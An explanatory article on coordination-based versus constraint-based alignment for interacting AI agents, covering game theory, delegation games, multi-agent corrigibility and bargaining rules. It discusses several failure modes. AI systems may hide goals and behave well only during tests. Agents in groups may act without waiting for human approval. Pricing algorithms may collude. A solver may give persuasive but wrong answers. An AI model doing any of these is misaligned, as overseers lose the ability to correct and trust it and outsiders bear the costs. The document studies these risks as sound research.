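# Cooperative coordination as an alignment strategy for interacting AI agents

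## What is the difference between constraining agents and coordinating them?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing an action, carrying it out and adjusting to the result. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and use tools to search the web, edit files, run code or send messages. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents. As more companies do so, agents with different owners increasingly act on the same code, markets and computer systems.

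AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has mostly worked on one agent at a time. In this approach, constraint-based alignment, developers shape or limit each agent separately through training, written principles, refusals and monitors. Researchers in coordination-based alignment start from the relations between agents, looking for bargains, contracts, conventions and institutions under which agents with different instructions reach good joint outcomes.

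### Agents and their principals

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and plans again. An agent fixing a bug, for example, reads the files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries something else. A chatbot that answers a single question has no such loop. An agent's harness, the software around the model, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as new text.

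Two agents form a multi-agent system if one can affect what the other does or knows. They don't need to exchange messages; editing the same file is enough. They can also have the same design. If a company starts a hundred copies of one agent, each with its own instructions and history, each copy counts as a separate agent.

An agent's principal is the person, group or organisation on whose behalf it acts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment narrowly, as acting according to the values and preferences of one's principal. Other writers use the word more broadly, to mean that the agent's conduct is good or beneficial. Agents that are aligned in the narrow sense may still fail to reach agreement when they have different principals. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent can both be aligned, each driving the hardest bargain it can,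 and never close a deal.

### Constraining a single agent

Developers do much of the shaping by training on feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well on those predictions. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also use another AI model to compare answers, which is called training on AI feedback. That model needs a standard to judge by, which can be a set of written principles, sometimes called a constitution, that describes how the trained model should behave and what takes priority when two aims clash. Developers can also put such principles into the instructions that the trained model receives each time it runs.

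This training is part of why a model refuses requests that its developer has ruled out, such as writing malware. Agents used in business can be restricted much further; Reid and colleagues describe customer-service agents that refuse to answer when they find no relevant source. An operator can also add guardrails outside the model by giving the agent only a few tools, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its actions, or having the harness wait for a person's approval before a payment goes through. Guardrails can catch problems that training failed to prevent, though they may miss some. They also narrow the agent's scope, so it can solve fewer problems.

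A developer can apply all of these tools without knowing which other agents the finished system will meet. This is a large practical advantage but also a limitation, because the right action often depends on what those agents do.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Suppose two agents, A and B, work for different companies and share one server. Each can cooperate by keeping its load moderate, or defect by flooding the server with requests so that its own jobs go first. The first number in each cell of the table is the payoff to A's principal, and the second is the payoff to B's.

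| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A either way, so it is A's dominant action, and by symmetry it is B's as well. Both therefore defect, and each gets 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. An agent that switched to cooperating would fall from 1 to 0. The game has no other equilibrium, because in every other cell at least one agent gains by switching to defection.

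Yet both principals would prefer the cell where each gets 2. Moving from (1,1) to (2,2) is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no such improvement is possible. In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate than if none do. This game is the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma.

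Neither agent here is misaligned in the narrow sense, since each serves its principal as well as it can, given what the other does. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that better information would not help, because both agents already know every payoff. Constraining only one agent does not help either. Suppose A's developer trains A never to flood a server. B's best reply is still to defect, and A's principal now gets 0 instead of 1. The rule helps A's principal only if B's developer adopts it too, so the developers face the same dilemma as their agents.

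### Coordination between agents

Dafoe and colleagues describe conditional commitment as a solution. If A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B cooperates, then B gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates. The hard part is making the commitment binding, because A could announce it and still defect afterwards. Much of coordination-based alignment consists of ways to make such commitments binding.

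Contracts do it by changing the payoffs. If the two companies agree on a fine of 2 for flooding the server, defecting against a cooperator brings 1 instead of 3, and defecting against a defector brings −1 instead of 1. Cooperating is then better in both cases. Any fine above 1 has the same effect. This assumes that somebody detects the flooding and collects the fine.

A mediator is a third party that agents can let decide for them. It might be instructed to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by staying out. If the other stays out, delegating is no worse than any choice the agent could make for itself. This mediator needs no power to fine anyone, but both agents have to trust it to follow its instructions.

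The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious agreement, but most real situations have many, which the parties rank differently. Bargaining is how they settle on one. What each party gets if the talks fail is its disagreement point. Suppose two agents are dividing ten hours of computing time, and each would get two hours without a deal. Both would do better with either a seven-three or a three-seven split, but they will still argue over which to choose. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, gives the example of two people who would rather attend any concert together than go alone, though one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Torges warns that systems from separate developers could have different rules for which deals are acceptable, so that each rejects offers the other regards as fair.

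A convention is a shared way of acting that each agent follows because it expects the others to, like driving on the left. A driver gains nothing by being the only one to depart from it, so ordinary traffic can flow without anyone enforcing it. When someone could gain by breaking the pattern, social reward and punishment are needed to maintain it, and Dafoe and colleagues call it a norm.

An institution is a set of rules, with a way of applying them, that governs how agents interact. The other tools often depend on institutions. For example, a contract may depend on a court, and a promise on a record of who has broken promises before. Institutions can also grow out of informal habits. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a file-sharing network, where users may begin by refusing to share with people who do not share, and the designers may later write that rule into the software so that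 it slows the service for anyone who contributes nothing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in discussing experiments on groups of Claude agents, notes that agents mostly lack this support so far, because they have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to.

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the two approaches by direction. Alignment is "vertical" coordination, between an agent and a principal whose wishes have priority. Cooperative AI, their name for the study of how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare, is mainly about "horizontal" coordination among several principals whose preferences all count. The two can overlap, as when a developer trains a single model to return favours for the sake of its relations with others. They differ in how much their benefit depends on other agents' responses. A ban on writing malware is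 useful whoever else is present, but a habit of returning favours is worth little unless the other agents respond to it.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. For example, keeping left and keeping right are both safe ways to drive, but a road where half the drivers do each is dangerous for everyone. Hammond and colleagues tested this kind of failure by training one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American rule of pulling right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian rule of pulling left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The researchers created the conflict between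 rules deliberately, so the figures are weak evidence of how often such conflicts arise in the world. They do show that two agents can block an ambulance that both are trying to let through, even when each correctly follows the rule it was taught.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome where agents with different but overlapping goals fall short of the Pareto frontier. The (1,1) cell therefore counts as conflict even though neither agent attacked the other. In their everyday example, an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If one assistant does this, its user gains a little convenience, but if everyone's assistant does it, the booking system stops working for all of them.

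Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. For example, two petrol stations can earn more at drivers' expense if they learn to match each other's high prices instead of competing, which keeps prices down. Hammond and colleagues cite an investigation which found that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations after German stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms in 2017. Pricing software can end up colluding without being instructed to, because high prices are profitable.

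The petrol stations are also in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Moving from (1,1) to (2,2) is a Pareto improvement for them, but the payoff table omits the drivers, who pay higher prices as a result. Whether a successful bargain is good therefore depends on how it affects people outside it, and any tool that helps agents keep promises to one another will also help them keep harmful ones. Dafoe and colleagues list exclusion and collusion first among the possible downsides of their own field.

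### From research agenda to deployment

Computer scientists were simulating groups of interacting agents by the 1970s, and in the 1990s they turned to auctions, negotiation and resource sharing. Many of machine learning's famous successes with more than one player, in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, came instead in games of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues sorted the literature roughly by keyword and found that work on such games received around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) papers, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Yet of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

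Jesse Clifton's 2019 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with systems far more powerful than any that existed then. The Center works to prevent suffering on a very large scale, and regards making AI systems more cooperative as one of the most promising ways to do so. One of Clifton's examples shows why conflict is wasteful even for the likely winner. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and each side loses *c* by fighting. War is then worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If both trust a simulator in which the first country wins a share *p* of runs, they can let a single run decide who takes the territory. The expected values are then *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*, so each country gets *c* more than war would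 give it. The scheme fails if they disagree about *p*, or if the loser can attack anyway. Honest information and credible commitment have remained central concerns of the field.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* was first drafted in August 2019, and two of its authors, Thore Graepel and Allan Dafoe, presented it in December 2020 at *Cooperative AI* (2020), a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. It widened the subject from catastrophic conflict to cooperation at every scale, including everyday cases such as a car needing a gap to change lanes. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) listed cooperative AI among twelve areas of safety research, under "systemic safety" rather than alignment. Their table of rough estimates gave it the highest mark for importance and neglect and the lowest for tractability.

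Agents that work in groups arrived soon afterwards, at first mostly inside single products. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists several, including Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel on the same task. In Anthropic's research feature for Claude, one agent plans a search and creates others to carry it out. Each of these teams has a single principal, so the most obvious risk is miscoordination.

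Encounters between agents with different principals have been less orderly. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in 2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Agents working for different people still met through shared documents, calendars and codebases, and consumers' own agents had begun to appear as "users" of company services. Anthropic reports that on GitHub, a large code-hosting site, the share of projects with activity from coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. *Agents of Chaos* reports that Moltbook, a social platform only for AI agents, drew 2.6 million registered agents, though that figure does not measure how many were active.

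### Replacing constraints or adding to them

The strong form of the case for coordination is that it could replace constraints. With good enough contracts, reputations and sanctions, developers would not have to align every agent internally, because a badly behaved agent would find no partners and the others would hold it back. This intuition comes from human societies, where law and commerce work tolerably well even though nobody designed people's characters. Hendrycks and Mazeika come close to this view when they hope that cooperative systems will "collectively domesticate egoistic or misaligned AIs". But they do not argue for replacing constraints, and their other eleven areas include honesty, transparency and an aversion to power.

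The strong form works only if enough of the agents already have aims that give them a reason to restrain a rogue agent, and if people are among the parties whose interests the bargains serve. Cooperative AI does not by itself ensure either condition. Dafoe and colleagues take agents' fundamental preferences as given and largely leave it to others to match an agent's preferences to its principal's.

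The weak form of the argument is that coordination could complement constraints. Developers would still train, limit and monitor each agent, and coordination would address the failures that can still occur between agents that serve their principals faithfully. Torges compares these failures to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments came to the brink of total nuclear war even though both would have considered it a moral catastrophe and were in that sense aligned with broad human values. Reid and colleagues reach a similar view on practical grounds, because some failures emerge from interactions that no single organisation's controls cover.

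The weak form is easier to accept, but constraints and coordination can interfere with each other. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes this tension in training. Agents that readily defer to a group make good teammates but are easier to draw into large-scale collusion. Agents that hold firmly to their own task are harder to lead astray but may escalate when another agent gets in their way. The weak form therefore holds only if adding coordination to existing constraints leaves people better off, including those whom no agent represented in the bargaining.

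## Why might neither approach be enough alone?

Training an agent to serve its principal and getting it to work well with other agents are separate problems. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) shows this with a simple model in which several principals each hand their decisions to their own agent, and only the agents act. Every outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents, which guides their choices, and another for the principals, which measures how good the outcome is for people.

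In one example, two self-driving cars, one carrying Ada and the other Ben, each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. A car's payoff is 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The payoff to Ada's car comes first in each cell.

| | Ben's car: autobahn | Ben's car: beachfront |
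|---|---|---|
| **Ada's car: autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Ada's car: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Taking the autobahn is the dominant action for both cars, so both take it and get 3 each. If they took different roads, they would average 4.

Suppose Ada and Ben want exactly what their cars want. Both cars are then perfectly aligned and make no mistakes, yet the passengers average 3 instead of 4. If the cars tossed a coin to decide which one takes the autobahn, each passenger would have an expected payoff of 4. But the car that lost the toss could still get 3 instead of 2 by taking the autobahn too, so the cars would need a way to enforce the result, such as a fine above 1.

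Now suppose Ada prefers the sea view. She gets 6 for the beachfront and 2 for the autobahn, with the same congestion costs, but her car still favours the autobahn. Both cars take it, which gives Ada −1 and Ben 3. A binding coin toss helps only somewhat. Half the time it sends Ada to the beachfront and Ben to the autobahn, and both get 6. The other half it swaps their roads, and both get 2. If Ada's car shared her preferences, it would choose the beachfront whatever Ben's car did, and both passengers would get 6 every time without any bargain.

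### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues divide the problem into control, between an agent and its principal, and cooperation, among the agents. Either can fail through poor alignment or poor capability, which gives four measures, each with a perfect score of 1.

*Individual alignment* measures how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. In their experiments, the researchers first shift each set of payoffs so that it averages zero and rescale it to a standard size, because doubling all the payoffs or adding 10 to each doesn't change the preferences they represent. Individual alignment is 1 − *d*/2, where *d* is the distance between the two rescaled sets. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. The car that ignores Ada's taste for the sea scores about 0.16.

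*Individual capability* is how close an agent comes to its best reply, given what the others do. The best reply scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

*Collective alignment* compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total payoff. It reaches 1 only if all the agents have identical preferences. The two cars score about 0.35 because each wants the autobahn to itself. This conflict limits what any amount of cooperation can achieve. The average payoff would be 6 if both cars could have their favourite outcome, but they can't, so the highest possible average is 4.

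*Collective capability* is how much of the loss from selfish play the agents avoid. For agents that make no individual mistakes, it is 0 if they do no better than in their worst Nash equilibrium, and 1 if they reach the highest possible average. The cars score 0 when both take the autobahn and 1 with a binding coin toss. The definition covers any method of cooperating, including commitments, communication, norms and institutions. Coordination-based alignment is mainly meant to raise this measure, while constraint-based alignment is mostly meant to improve individual alignment.

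### What the measures guarantee

No single measure guarantees a good outcome. Suppose the two companies sharing a server each get 100 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 101 and the other gets −1. Defecting still pays more whatever the other company does, so both defect and get 0 instead of 100. Each loses 98% of the range between its best and worst payoffs, even though its agent serves it faultlessly. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this share can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

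Adding almost perfect collective alignment is still not enough to guarantee a good outcome. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If they name the same number, both receive it. Otherwise, both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. The players want nearly the same thing, a high minimum. Yet naming 99 earns more than naming 100 against an opponent who names 100, naming 98 earns more than naming 99 against one who names 99, and so on down to the only equilibrium, where both name 2.

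Perfect individual alignment and perfect capabilities of both kinds guarantee an outcome on the principals' Pareto frontier, though it may not have the highest average payoff. Suppose an hour of computing time is worth 1 to Ada and 2 to Ben, but Ada's agent counts payoffs on a scale ten times larger than hers. Agents that maximise their combined total will value the hour at 10 for Ada and 2 for Ben, and give it to Ada. Giving it to Ben instead would raise the average but hurt Ada, so the outcome is still on the frontier. The agents are sure to reach the highest average only if their scales match their principals' or if collective alignment is perfect too.

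The main theorem limits how much the principals can lose when the scores are imperfect:

*L* ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *mᵢ*(1 − IA*ᵢ*) + *r*[(*w*₀ − *wₑ*) + (1 − CC)(*w*ₘₐₓ − *w*₀)] + *R*

*L* is the gap between the best average payoff the *n* principals could have had and the average they got. In the first term, IA*ᵢ* is the individual alignment of principal *i*'s agent, *mᵢ* is the size of that principal's stakes, and *K* is a constant that depends on the choice of distance. In the second term, *w*ₘₐₓ is the highest average payoff the agents could reach, *w*₀ is their average in the worst equilibrium, and *wₑ* is the worst average possible given their individual mistakes. CC is collective capability, and *r* converts the agents' units of payoff into the principals'. *R* accounts for mismatched scales, and is zero if the scales match or collective alignment is perfect.

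When Ada and Ben share their cars' preferences, the first term is zero. The cars make no individual mistakes, so *w*₀ and *wₑ* are both 3. Since *w*ₘₐₓ is 4 and CC is 0, the limit is 1, which is exactly what the passengers lose.

Better training can shrink the first term and better contracts can shrink (1 − CC), and each can do so without changing the other term. This is the most precise argument available for using both approaches, but *L* counts only principals. It leaves out people who have no agent in the game, such as the drivers in the petrol-station example, and this omission matters for collusion.

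The researchers also generated random games with about ten outcomes each, varying one measure while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. These simulations check the mathematics but are not evidence about language models, whose payoffs nobody can write down. Capability was also much harder than alignment to estimate from limited observations. Watching an agent work alone doesn't show how well it will cooperate, because individual and cooperative capability can occur in any combination.

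This is a problem for the usual way of testing models. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out that developers mostly train and test models against things that don't react, such as a fixed set of questions. After release, people, companies and other programs adapt to the model, so earlier results may stop predicting later ones. For example, a navigation app that has learned that a side street is usually empty will fill it by sending drivers there. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that it is unhelpful to treat getting an AI's objective right as the main problem, since a system can meet its specification perfectly and still take part in harmful group behaviour. That can happen, but the conclusion goes too far, because in the version where Ada wants the beachfront, getting the objective right is the whole solution.

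### Why aligned agents may fail to strike a bargain

One might expect very capable agents to find good bargains by themselves. Torges argues that even superintelligent ones might not, for two reasons.

One reason is that the systems' rules for acceptable deals may clash, since no single rule is the only reasonable one. For example, one system might propose a division of a territory that the other must accept or go to war. Others can exploit a system that accepts any offer, so its developer may want it to commit in advance to refusing unfair ones, even if war would be worse for both sides. The system could also pick up such a commitment by imitating people. If the proposer thinks it fair to keep 70% of the territory, and the responder has committed to refusing anything below 40%, they will fight, even if each would have preferred the other's idea of a fair deal to war.

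The other reason is that agents may start with different beliefs. When agents have private information, each needs a prior, a starting estimate of what the others want and can do, and many priors are reasonable. If one system makes a threat it will carry out, and the other's prior leads it to think the threat is a bluff, they may end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

Greater intelligence does not obviously help with either problem. Two systems could negotiate over which standard of fairness to use, but each standard favours one of them, so they would face the same kind of disagreement again. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". Some agents may be reasonable enough to work out a shared standard, but nothing ensures that training will produce such agents.

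The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Torges cites studies of the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students usually ranged from 42% to 48%, while across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies also find less cooperation between people from different cultures than within one culture, but Torges treats this finding as weak support because distrust of strangers could also explain it. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same human writing, so their fairness norms may differ less than those of separate human societies. Still, the same training procedure can produce incompatible rules from different random starting settings.

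### Could the principals deploy one joint agent?

If two developers can coordinate well enough to make their systems compatible, it seems they could avoid the problem by building one system together. Torges agrees that this would be the better solution overall. A joint system would have no counterpart to misunderstand or bargain with, and the developers would find it harder to back out of such an agreement.

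The developers would then have to bargain over how the system weighs their different goals and who owns what share of it. Torges thinks people today are better placed to settle this than their more capable successors would be. People today know less about which arrangement will favour whom, so they have less to fight over, and they can all see the value of avoiding a catastrophe.

Developers may still prefer separate systems because merging two organisations is expensive. Torges knows of no case of organisations merging to solve this kind of coordination problem, and notes that they usually adopt common standards instead. An agreement on compatible features needs little enforcement, since a developer that departs from it also hurts itself. But reaching one is uncertain in a close race, where each developer may fix its design before seeing the other's. If one is clearly ahead, the other can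 adapt to its design.

The objection is therefore strongest for a few developers building very powerful systems and much weaker for ordinary agents. A buyer and a seller each want an agent on their own side, and millions of people whose agents meet online will never negotiate a joint design. Running everyone's affairs through one agent would also concentrate power and create a single point of failure.

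### Corrigibility does not always carry over to groups

Many safety proposals rely on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The standard model is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true and decides correctly, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person stops the action when it would do harm. So an agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to defer to them.

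*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends this idea to two agents that can always ask a human for supervision, including a case where one defends against the other. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines whether agents that are corrigible alone stay corrigible together. It defines a group as corrigible only if it is an equilibrium for every agent to wait and there is no equilibrium in which an agent would rather do something else.

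In one example of the problem, the AI systems of two countries both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system can act at once or wait for its government.

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **System 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| **System 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 |

If its rival is switched off, a system's payoff is 5 for waiting and 4 for acting, so each system is corrigible by itself. When both are running, mutual waiting is an equilibrium that gives each system 6. But mutual action is also an equilibrium, because a system that waits while its rival acts gets 2 instead of 3. The group is therefore incorrigible by the strict definition.

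The example shows that such a failure is possible, but gives little evidence of how likely it is. Agrawal and colleagues chose the payoffs as an illustration, and with these payoffs a system does better to wait whenever it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is more than one in three. When both are waiting, neither gains by acting first, so no fine is needed to keep them waiting. But each needs good reason to believe that the other will wait, which a convention or a verified agreement can provide.

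In the paper's general model, the agents and the human all receive the same payoff, so they are not rivals, but the human sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose an agent's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and *β* measures how erratic the human is. A single agent will defer to the human if |*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/2*β*. It therefore defers when it is unsure and the human is reliable, but not when it is confident and the human is erratic, because the human might make the wrong decision.

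If the value of two agents' actions together is the sum of their separate values, corrigibility carries over, for any number of agents. Otherwise it can fail. Suppose an agent has *μ* = 0.4, with *σ* and *β* both set to 1, so that it waits whenever the mean is at most 0.5. Suppose also that the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. If the other agent is going to act anyway, this agent's action adds 0.55 on average, which is above the limit, so it acts without asking. Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because even a small departure from it can break the result.

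The two kinds of failure have different remedies. In the general model, a perfectly reliable human would solve the problem, because waiting would then never be worse than acting. In the cable crisis, each system needs assurance about its rival, which better judgement by either government would not provide. A developer could not find either failure by checking that its own agent waits for approval when running alone.

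### Replacing constraints with incentives

As argued above, constraining agents separately is not enough. Some researchers go further and suggest that well-designed incentives could replace much of the direct correction used now. One proposal applies this idea to a pair of agents, another to the parts of a single system, and a third to the relationship between a system and its developer.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds on Gary Becker's 1968 economic theory that a rational offender weighs the gain from a crime against the likelihood and severity of punishment. The paper treats alignment as designing an equilibrium between a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which can check the answers. Ordinary training may reward the solver for an answer that is persuasive but wrong. Let *Ω* be the size of that temptation, and let *P*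 be the difference between the solver's reward for a sound answer and its reward when an audit catches a bad one. When the auditor checks a share *Ω*/*P* of the answers, the solver's expected reward is the same for sound and bad answers.

The auditor has incentives too. Suppose it gains 4 for catching a bad answer, loses 1 for every audit and loses another 1 for a false alarm. It then breaks even on auditing when 60% of answers are sound. With *Ω* = 1 and *P* = 4, 60% of answers are sound at equilibrium and the auditor audits 25% of all answers. Doubling the punishment *P* to 8 leaves the share of sound answers at 60%, because the auditor responds by halving its audit rate to 12.5%. Raising the reward for a catch from 4 to 9 does increase the share of sound answers, to 80%.

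Learning agents may not settle at this equilibrium because it is generally unstable. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had a controller keep adjusting the rewards during training, choosing among eight sets based on how well each had recently worked. They tested this on a small coding model with 7 billion parameters. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test to try to make the program fail. Over training, the share of all attempts that produced a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With fixed rewards, or with the solver training alone, it stayed around 60%.

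On 400 problems from another benchmark, the solver gave wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% under a simple fixed reward. It also declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems. The researchers trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much the results vary between runs. People also had to decide beforehand what the controller should aim for, including how much worse a missed error is than a refusal. Auditors are unusually easy to reward correctly in coding, because running a program shows whether it works. The researchers present the method as a complement to guardrails.

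Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, compares training on human feedback to a city with no property rights, where police must watch every transaction. In a city with good institutions, people mostly behave well because cheating leaves them worse off than trading. Chai proposes building such institutions inside a single AI system, whose parts, such as those for reasoning, knowledge and rules, would compete for computing resources. If one part helped to invent a false answer, the parts holding stored facts and rules would detect the conflict, and that part would receive fewer resources in later rounds.

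The paper offers no experiment showing that this approach produces aligned behaviour. The approach also would not transfer easily to agents with different owners, because no one can set budgets for rival companies' agents the way a designer can for the parts of one system. Chai also admits that the parts could settle into a bad equilibrium, such as always giving bland answers that provoke no objection, and that people would still have to choose the values and correct the system's behaviour from outside.

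Cano's *On Bilateral Contractualism as a Condition for Alignment* considers an agreement between an AI system and its developer. Training may give a system an internal goal that differs from what its developer rewards. If revealing that goal leads to retraining or deletion, the system has a reason to hide it and behave well only during tests. Cano proposes making honesty the better option for the system. A developer might respond to a disclosed problem with temporary restrictions and further testing, and reward the system for admitting uncertainty.

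The contract would work only if the developer could make honesty worth more to the system than concealment. Suppose a system values the full pursuit of its goal at 100 and has a 30% chance of losing everything if it hides the goal. Hiding is then worth 70, so an honest system would have to keep at least 70. That may be acceptable for a harmless goal, but not for a dangerous one. If the chance of detection were 95%, the developer would need to leave the system only 5. The contract therefore depends heavily on monitoring, one of the constraints it was meant to relieve. Cano claims only that rewarding honesty is more stable than punishing every disclosure, and accepts that current systems may lack the stable goals the argument assumes.

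### What coordination leaves unsolved

*Solving coordination won't solve alignment*, a Substack essay, disputes the idea that advanced AIs will have to solve alignment to work together. It argues that most coordination doesn't require solving two open problems in alignment, namely shaping what a new mind ends up wanting and overseeing a mind more capable than oneself.

When an agent starts copies of itself and gives each a task, the copies may diverge as they receive different instructions and information. But they are no more capable than the agent supervising them, so ordinary monitoring can work. Independent agents can rely on the tools people already use with strangers, such as reputation and law, and may also have tools that people lack, such as cryptographic proof of which code another agent is running. All these methods let agents deal safely with one another even if no one understands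 how their values formed.

The argument is convincing against the strong claim for coordination. Contracts and courts change an agent's incentives but not its aims, and it may act on those aims when nobody can detect a violation. The solver and auditor are a partial exception, because their rewards change the models during training. But this method still depends on someone being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which becomes harder as the solver grows more capable than its auditor.

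The essay acknowledges that an AI building a successor smarter than itself would face the same alignment problem people face now. An AI that wanted to preserve its own goals would have a reason to solve it. But the essay tentatively suggests that AIs that simply follow instructions or want to finish their research are at least as likely. Such an AI would build the more capable system without caring whether it was aligned with anyone.

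## Can agents with conflicting goals bargain their way to a settlement?

Economists describe a bargaining problem by its set of feasible outcomes, meaning every result the parties could bring about by agreeing, and its disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if the talks fail. A deal has to give each party at least as much as it would get at the disagreement point, because no party has a reason to accept less.

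In the earlier example, two agents divide ten hours on a server. Without a deal, each gets two hours and the other six go unused. Suppose an hour is worth 1 to agent 1's principal and 2 to agent 2's. If agent 1 gets *x* hours, the payoffs are *u*₁ = *x* and *u*₂ = 2(10 − *x*), and the disagreement point is (2, 4). Both agents can accept any *x* from 2 to 8. All of these splits are on the Pareto frontier, because one agent can gain an hour only if the other loses it, so agreeing to use all ten hours doesn't determine how to divide them.

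### Three rules for ten hours

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome with the largest product of gains, (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the disagreement payoffs. Here the product is (*x* − 2)(16 − 2*x*). It is 16 when *x* is 4 or 6 and reaches its maximum of 18 when *x* is 5, so each agent gets five hours.

Nash listed four conditions that a reasonable rule should meet, and proved that only the product formula meets them all. The rule should never choose an outcome if another available one would make one party better off without making anyone worse off. It should treat the parties equally if their positions are identical. Its choice should not depend on the units used to measure each party's payoffs. Nor should its choice change when someone removes an option it would not have chosen.

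Other rules are also defensible. An egalitarian might want both sides to gain equally from the deal, which means *x* − 2 = 16 − 2*x*, or six hours for agent 1. A utilitarian might want the largest total payoff. The total is 20 − *x*, so agent 1 should get as little as it will accept, which is two hours.

| Rule | Hours for agent 1 | Hours for agent 2 | Gain to agent 1 | Gain to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
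| Nash solution | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Equal gains | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Largest total | 2 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| No deal | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1 does best under the equal-gains rule and agent 2 under the largest-total rule. If each insists on the rule that favours it, agent 1 demands six hours and agent 2 demands eight, but the server has only ten. They can't reach a deal, and each ends up with three hours fewer than under the Nash solution.

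Agents can also gain by lying, and the lie that works depends on the rule. Under equal gains, agent 2 can get five hours instead of four by pretending an hour is worth only 1 to its principal. Under the largest total, agent 1 can get eight hours instead of two by pretending an hour is worth 3. Neither lie works on the Nash solution, which doesn't depend on the units used to measure value, but agent 1 can raise its share from five hours to six by pretending it would get four hours without a deal.

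### Disagreeing about what is fair

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of clash normative disagreement. The parties all want a deal but follow different principles for choosing one. This is a formal version of Torges's worry that separate developers may give their systems incompatible standards of fairness.

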